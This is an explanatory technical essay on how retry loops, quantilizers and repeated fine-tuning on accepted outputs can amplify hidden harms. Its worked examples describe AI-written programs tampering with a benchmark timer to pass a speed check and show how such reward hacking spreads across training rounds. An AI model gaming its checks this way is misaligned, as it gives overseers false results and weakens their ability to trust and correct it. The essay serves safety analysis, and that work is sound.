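A penalty for each draw limits the density ratio but doesn't show whether the accepted outputs are harmful. A programmer who can recognize the harm can measure its rate among accepted outputs directly. With a pass rate of 0.02, proving a 1 per cent limit on that rate from the base harm took about 15,000 harmless runs, of which about 300 would produce a passing output. If rejected outputs do no damage, the programmer can inspect only these 300. If none of them is harmful, the true rate among accepted outputs is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

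The number of draws is the same, but there are 50 times fewer outputs to inspect. The test also accounts for the harmful outputs that a check rejects, which the bound from the base harm cannot do.

The programmer can use such a test to set the threshold. For the slow program at 1.5x, collecting 300 accepted programs takes about 30,000 draws, and there is a 3 per cent chance that at least one of them has been tampered with. At 2x it takes about 3 million draws, and about three of the 300 would have been tampered with. The programmer would nearly always reject 2x and keep 1.5x. If no threshold passes the test, the loop should return nothing for that kind of task.

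Trying many thresholds on the same 300 outputs would make the test unreliable, because one of them might look clean by luck. Gui and colleagues avoided this problem when setting limits on N by using half of each task's data to decide whether a reward model's highest scores were misleading and, if so, which N to use. They then measured the result on the other half. For the six combinations with misleading top scores, the chosen limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points. A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, was about as good at predicting where a limit would help.

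The test should measure the share of harmful outputs among those returned, not the harm per call. A programmer could bring the harm per call of the 8x loop below any target by lowering K, because the loop would more often return nothing, but nearly all the programs it did return would be tampered with. The result applies only to the model, prompt and type of task that supplied the 300 outputs. An inspector who can't recognize an exploit will also count it as harmless.

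## Acceptance at every step and across training rounds

So far, the program has drawn a complete new output after each failure. On a long task, it can save a great deal of computing by checking each step and retrying only the one that failed, but the number of draws then no longer limits the harm.

### Retrying one step at a time

Suppose a task has 20 steps and each step passes its check half the time, whatever happened before. A program that retries each step until it passes makes two draws per step on average, or 40 in all. Retrying makes each passing step twice as likely as under P. These factors multiply across the steps, so a complete sequence of passing steps is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under P.

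A program could instead run all 20 steps and accept only the runs in which every step passed. This program would return sequences with exactly the same probabilities, but only one run in a million would pass.

| Steps in the task | Steps drawn on average, retrying each step | Steps drawn on average, retrying the whole task | Density ratio of a passing sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
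| 5 | 10 | 160 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 40 | 21 million | 1.05 million |

With single outputs, the density ratio can't exceed the average number of draws, because a program can return only what it has drawn. A step-by-step loop assembles its result from parts, so two draws at each of 20 steps can combine in about a million ways, and the loop in effect searches all of them. Wald's identity still limits the harm from any single draw, but not the harm from a combination of steps. Limiting each step to two draws helps only partly, since the ratio can still reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

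### Dead ends

The two designs return different results when early steps affect later pass rates. Suppose the speed-up program first asks the model for a plan and then for code that follows it. Every plan passes. Half the plans are good, and code written from them honestly reaches 2x half the time. The other half are hopeless, and code written from them passes only by tampering with the timer, which happens once in 1,000 attempts.

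A loop that starts again with a new plan after each failure returns a tampered program about once in 500 runs. If the loop instead keeps the plan and retries only the code, it returns a tampered program in half of its runs, because it never abandons a hopeless plan. It also needs about 500 draws on average instead of eight. If the loop drops a plan after ten failed attempts at the code, the tampered share falls to about one in 100.

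### Taylor's two games

Taylor used two simple games to show how separate choices add to the risk. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. If a quantilizer with q at 12.5 per cent handles the games separately, it picks each number at random between 0.875 and 1. If it handles them as a pair, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

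Suppose the only harmful pairs are those in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. The quantilizer that handles the games separately produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times the base harm. The quantilizer that handles the pair as a whole produces one in eight tries, which is eight times the base harm and exactly the limit for its fraction.

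A retry loop for either version draws 16 numbers on average, either eight for each game or eight pairs. The separate version earns more on average, 1.875 compared with 1.67, because it selects more strongly. A quantilizer that handles the pair with q at 1 in 64 earns slightly more, about 1.88, with the same limit of 64 times the base harm, but a retry loop would have to draw 128 numbers on average to imitate it.

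### When harm adds up

The limit is again eight if each game has its own hidden harm and the total harm is the sum of the two. Separate selection makes each number at most eight times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm of each game, and therefore the total, rises at most eightfold. If harms add in the same way across the task with 20 steps and a pass rate of one half, the limit falls from about a million times the base harm to twice the base harm. This requires the steps to be independent, so that selection at one step doesn't change the options at another.

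Taylor warned that it can be dangerous to assume that the harms of separate actions simply add up. Her example is an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with equal probability under the base distribution. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer starts it.

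No single trade does any harm, and each is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But a rule that picks one particular trade every minute makes the whole sequence of trades 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. The trader could therefore be more than twice as harmful as random trading, which would be the limit if harm added up across trades.

Taylor didn't expect a quantilizer that chose each trade separately to write such a program, and she thought separate quantilization was usually safe. She asked for an assumption about harm that would allow separate quantilization but still rule out the trading case. A partial answer is to assume that only a limited number of steps can combine to do harm. If the steps are independent and the total harm is a sum of parts that each depend on at most m steps, the total is at most 1/αᵐ times the base harm, however long the task is.

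For example, suppose a program keeps two backup copies of a file, and an agent edits the code that manages each copy. One edit in ten passes a speed test. One edit in 100 deletes its copy, and these edits always pass. Only losing both copies does harm. Two unselected edits delete both copies once in 10,000 runs, whereas two accepted edits do so once in 100. The ratio is 100, as the formula gives for m = 2, although the loop makes only 20 draws on average.

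### Kosoy's quantilal control

Even harm from a single step can grow with the length of the task if earlier steps lead to it. Suppose an agent searches nested folders, and at each of 20 levels it either goes deeper or stops, with equal probability under its base policy. Only opening the last folder does harm. If a check accepts only moves that go deeper, the agent opens that folder every time instead of about once in a million runs.

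Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives an algorithm for choosing actions in this kind of task, modeled as a finite Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and its current state and chosen action determine the probability of each next state. Every state has a known reward, and the weight given to rewards shrinks by a constant factor with each step.

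The hidden harm must also depend only on the state and add up over time in the same way. Nobody knows which states are harmful, only that the expected harm of a base policy σ is at most η. Let Z(s) be the share of time that an agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. In the worst case, all the harm is in the state whose share has risen most compared with the base policy. The guaranteed result of a policy π is therefore

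average reward under π − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states)

A *quantilal policy* maximizes this guarantee. In the folder example, always going deeper would raise the ratio for the last folder to about a million, so it would be worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeded about a million times η.

If an agent could divide its time among states freely, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But an agent often has to pass through some states to reach others, so the best policy can't be described simply in terms of a top fraction. It still only needs to consider the current state when choosing an action. It may have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer in the same setting never needs to. Which policy is best can also depend on where the agent starts, since the starting point affects which states are rare under the base policy.

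Kosoy finds the policy by linear programming, which maximizes a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The constraints make these shares add up to 1, match the transition probabilities, and exclude any state that the base policy never visits. The agent then picks each action in proportion to its best share in the current state. The computing time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary maximization in such a process is also polynomial, so the added caution doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder.

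The algorithm needs a complete list of states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for a language model working on a computer. Taylor's trading example fits the framework only if each state records all trades so far. That would create more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for even a polynomial algorithm to be useful.

### Training on accepted outputs

Accepted outputs can also become training data, in which case selection changes the base distribution. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers choose prompts, generate several answers to each, select the best with a reward model, and train the language model to produce the selected answers. Lambert considers this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind.

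In theory, if a model learns to reproduce the accepted outputs perfectly, its new distribution is P restricted to outputs that pass the check. Applying the same check again changes nothing, because all of the new model's outputs already pass.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a softer rule that picks one of K outputs at random, favoring those with higher rewards. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeating this rule across training rounds leaves the model unchanged only when all its outputs have the same reward. Otherwise, as long as the model initially has some chance of producing an output with the highest reward, it converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with that reward. A retry loop with the highest possible threshold samples from the same distribution, so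 repeating the softer rule enough times can select as strongly as the strictest threshold.

### Raising the bar each round

Training converges faster when each round keeps a fixed fraction of the current model's outputs, because the threshold rises as the model improves. If a round keeps the top tenth, it multiplies the density ratio of the surviving outputs by ten. Six such rounds reach the top millionth of the original distribution, but each round needs only ten draws per output kept.

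With 1,000 training examples per round, six rounds take 60,000 draws. Collecting 1,000 outputs from the top millionth directly would take a billion draws. The table applies this to the speed-up example, again with perfect imitation and enough draws for the frequencies to hold.

| Round | Share of the original distribution that remains | Lowest timer reading kept | Model's programs that tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
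| 0 | All | None | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.2x | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.5x | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Between 1.5x and 2x | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2x | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Between 2x and 4x | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | The tampered reading | All |

If someone put the final model in a retry loop, nearly every draw would pass. That pass rate reflects only the selection added by the loop, and the bound it gives is relative to the final model's base harm. Relative to the original model, the density ratio is a million, so a safety test of the original gives very little information about the final model.

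With only 1,000 examples per round, the outcome depends heavily on chance. The first 10,000 draws have about a 1 per cent chance of including a tampered program. If one is included, it makes up a thousandth of the training set, and tampering becomes dominant within three more rounds. Otherwise, a model that only copied its examples would never tamper.

### Fixed and rising targets

A response to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested improving a model gradually by feeding its outputs back into it. Marks describes this idea for agents in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The agent first learns to imitate records of people doing a task, each labelled with the reward it earned. When asked for a high reward, the agent acts like the people who earned that reward. It then starts to act for itself, and its attempts are added to the training data.

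Marks compares three ways of setting the target. A fixed reward makes the agent resemble a satisficer. A percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, makes it a quantilizer whose target rises as its results improve. Giving higher rewards exponentially more weight makes it behave more like a maximizer. Marks prefers the percentile, but under perfect imitation the fixed reward has the advantage that selection stops once the agent reaches it, whereas a rising percentile has no natural stopping point.

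In the discussion of the post, a reader argued that an agent that found one way of cheating for an enormous reward might adopt it at once. Marks replied with the example of an agent that remembers 10,000 attempts and imitates the top 500. A single cheat is only one of those 500, and an agent that cheated every time would imitate the other 499 badly, so cheating should spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct it.

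The reply is right about the first step, but the spread then speeds up. The agent now cheats in 0.2 per cent of its attempts. If 10,000 new attempts replace the old ones, 20 of them are cheats, and they make up 4 per cent of the next top 500. That share rises to 80 per cent after another replacement and 100 per cent after a third. People would have 30,000 attempts to notice the problem, but most of the change would come in the last 20,000.

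Another reader raised the difficulty from Taylor's games, that actions can each look human but add up to a course of action no human would take. Marks proposed experiments in simple simulated worlds to see how quickly unwanted behaviour appears, but the post doesn't include results.

### Keeping some of the original data

Marks also suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human records. This helps less than it seems to if the agent still aims at the top 5 per cent of the combined data, because most human records fall below that target. In the speed-up example, with perfect imitation, tampering takes over after six rounds instead of five.

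Adding the original data after selection works better. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit for this design, and their proof also covers a rule that keeps the top fraction q. If accepted outputs make up a share w of each round's training data and w is smaller than q, no output's density ratio ever exceeds

(1 − w)/(1 − w/q)

With q at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the limit is 1.9 however many rounds there are, but the model can hardly improve. When w is larger than q, the proof gives no limit. If accepted outputs make up half the training data and q is 0.1, the tampered program accounts for half of the model's outputs after nine rounds.

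The researchers tested their theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. When they selected pictures that a classifier recognized as aeroplanes, the model produced mostly aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then selected pictures that the classifier recognized confidently, whatever the category. This rule wasn't designed to favour any category, but the mix became steadily more uneven. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. They kept only one picture in 20, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

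Original data may not be enough to protect a model when someone manipulates the choices that guide its training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments with such manipulation, also on CIFAR-10, and concludes that a limited amount of real data failed to defend the model.

The standard of selection can also shift during training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who gradually come to prefer what a system shows them. If the system trains only on their choices, one output comes to dominate, and which one depends on small initial advantages. With enough reference data, the system settles into the same stable mixture wherever it starts.

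### How real training differs from perfect imitation

Real training sets often leave out the hardest prompts. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model reorders a list of items, and a program keeps the first of eight responses that ranks the right item first and meets a few formal conditions. This is first-accepted sampling with a limit of eight attempts. For both the small and the large model, only about 32 per cent of prompts produced an accepted response. The other prompts had no direct effect on training, so the model's behaviour on them could change only through what it learned from other prompts.

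The method of selection affects which prompts remain. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt, which resembles best-of-N, retains every prompt. Keeping the five best answers overall applies one cut-off to all prompts and favours the easy ones, so in this example it keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes that exact rejection sampling often accepts very few samples, so practitioners use methods such as best-of-N that always keep the same fraction. This solves the shortage of training data, but keeping a fixed fraction also makes selection compound from round to round.

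Many projects add further selection rules after the check. *EvolveSearch* (2025) trains a web-search agent. It keeps attempts whose reward reaches a threshold, chooses the one with the most tool calls for each question, and then keeps those with the most tool calls overall. The reward threshold is fixed, but the number of tool calls has no ceiling, so repeated rounds can keep increasing it. A model that perfectly imitated such a training set would not reproduce P restricted to passes.

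The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four rounds of training for a model that works with images and text. In each round, the developers collected correct answers from their latest model, used them to train a better starting point, and then applied reinforcement learning again. They report steady improvement with the same verifiers throughout. This doesn't contradict the result for perfect imitation, because they added harder prompts each round and the reinforcement learning also changed the model. They had to filter out endless repetition and excessive reasoning separately, which suggests that such answers could pass the verifiers.

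Restarting training from an earlier model doesn't undo the selection. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) collected about a million accepted examples from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, then used them to train a clean copy from before that stage. A copy that imitated the examples perfectly would inherit their distribution, whatever it had been before. Real training is imperfect, so some of the earlier model's habits probably survive.

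Imperfect imitation can also produce outputs that were never in the training set. A network trained on 1,000 fast programs may write a new kind of program that the original model would almost never have written, and the recorded pass rates don't limit how often it does so. A programmer who has kept the original language model can check for this by sampling texts from the new model and estimating its KL divergence from the original. Six rounds of perfect imitation, each keeping the top tenth, would give a divergence of 13.8. A much higher estimate would show that the model has moved further than selection alone can explain, though an average over a few thousand texts could still miss a rare exploit.
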